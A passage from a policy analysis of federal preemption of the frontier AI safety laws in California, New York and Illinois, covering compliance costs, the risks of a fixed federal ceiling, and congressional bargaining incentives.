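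The cost argument is weaker for these laws because they are similar. New York's governor rewrote her state's law to follow California's, and Fortune describes the Illinois bill as building on both. Institute for Law & AI analysts describe the June draft's transparency and incident reporting duties as similar to those in California and New York. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds mostly adjustments to the state rules, such as a different penalty structure and a new definition of a serious incident.

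These laws rarely conflict. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger, also meets California's deadline, and an audit done for Illinois breaks no rule in the other two states. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with California's law costs $5 million a year and each of the two similar laws adds $1 million. The total would be $7 million a year, or 1.4 percent of annual revenue for a company at $500 million, the level at which the main duties begin in California and New York. The additional laws would have to be much more expensive to significantly burden a company of that size.

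By the same arithmetic, fifty near-copies would cost that company $54 million, almost 11 percent of its revenue, which is the kind of outcome developers fear. The cost would be higher if the states stopped copying one another. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But frontier laws apply to a handful of AI developers rather than the vast number of ordinary businesses covered by privacy laws, and only three states have passed one.

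State laws differ more in other areas of AI. A small company that sells hiring software may have to follow different rules on discrimination, disclosure and record-keeping in each state where it has customers. The July bill would not help that company, because it displaces only state laws on catastrophic risk. Those laws are the most alike from state to state, and they apply to the companies best able to pay for compliance. The June draft would have helped startups more by overriding rules such as California's on training data, but it was much harder for Democrats to support.

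### Why a ceiling is risky in a fast-moving field

The strongest objection to a ceiling is that Congress might set it and then leave it for years. California's law failed to cover the Hugging Face breach, but its legislature can fix that in a single session. If a federal law with a ceiling had the same gap, Congress would need 60 senators and a president's signature to close it, and no state could act in the meantime. States also test ideas before Congress adopts them. Illinois, for example, required yearly audits before they appeared in the FRONTIER Act.

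When federal law limits what states can do, safety also depends on whoever runs the Commerce Department. The July bill lets the Secretary suspend a dangerous model but does not require it, and the Secretary serves a president who has called the danger a hoax. ARI adds that the bill lets the developer of a risky model weigh the benefits against the risks and make the initial decision on whether to release it. If the Secretary failed to act, the states would be the safeguard, but the bill would keep them from writing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

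These objections apply more to a permanent ceiling on state law than to preemption in general. A ceiling would avoid most of them if it took effect only when the federal duties did, covered only companies with those duties, and expired after three years. Advocates who reject every form of preemption may end up with no federal law, and none of the three state laws allows anyone to stop the release of a dangerous model.

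### How January changes the bargaining

What each side will accept depends on what it gets if the talks fail. During 2025 and 2026, developers could hope that Republican leaders would attach preemption to a must-pass bill and give Democrats little in return. They tried twice and failed, and from January they will control neither chamber's schedule, so developers who want a national rule will need to offer Democrats something for it.

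Without a deal, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force and other states can copy them. That makes waiting easier for Democrats, but it is still risky because Trump's Justice Department can keep challenging state laws until January 2029 and a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Republicans who want no federal duties on AI developers can still block a bill with 41 Senate votes, but that leaves the state laws in place.

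Suppose companies everywhere already follow the strictest state's rule, which has a strictness of 8. A Republican senator whose ideal is 2 would accept a federal ceiling at 5, because it would put the rules 3 points from her ideal instead of 6. A Democrat whose ideal is 9 would refuse, because the ceiling would put the rules 4 points from that ideal instead of 1. A floor at 5 would change nothing for either senator. No bargain based on strictness alone would appeal to both more than current law.

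A deal therefore has to include something that states cannot provide. The power to suspend a model nationwide is the most valuable example, and testing at national laboratories is another. Democrats might give up some state authority for these if the tests were mandatory, and Republicans might accept them in return for a single set of reporting rules. Cantwell, who insisted on laboratory tests in September, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and so is in line to take it over from Cruz in January.
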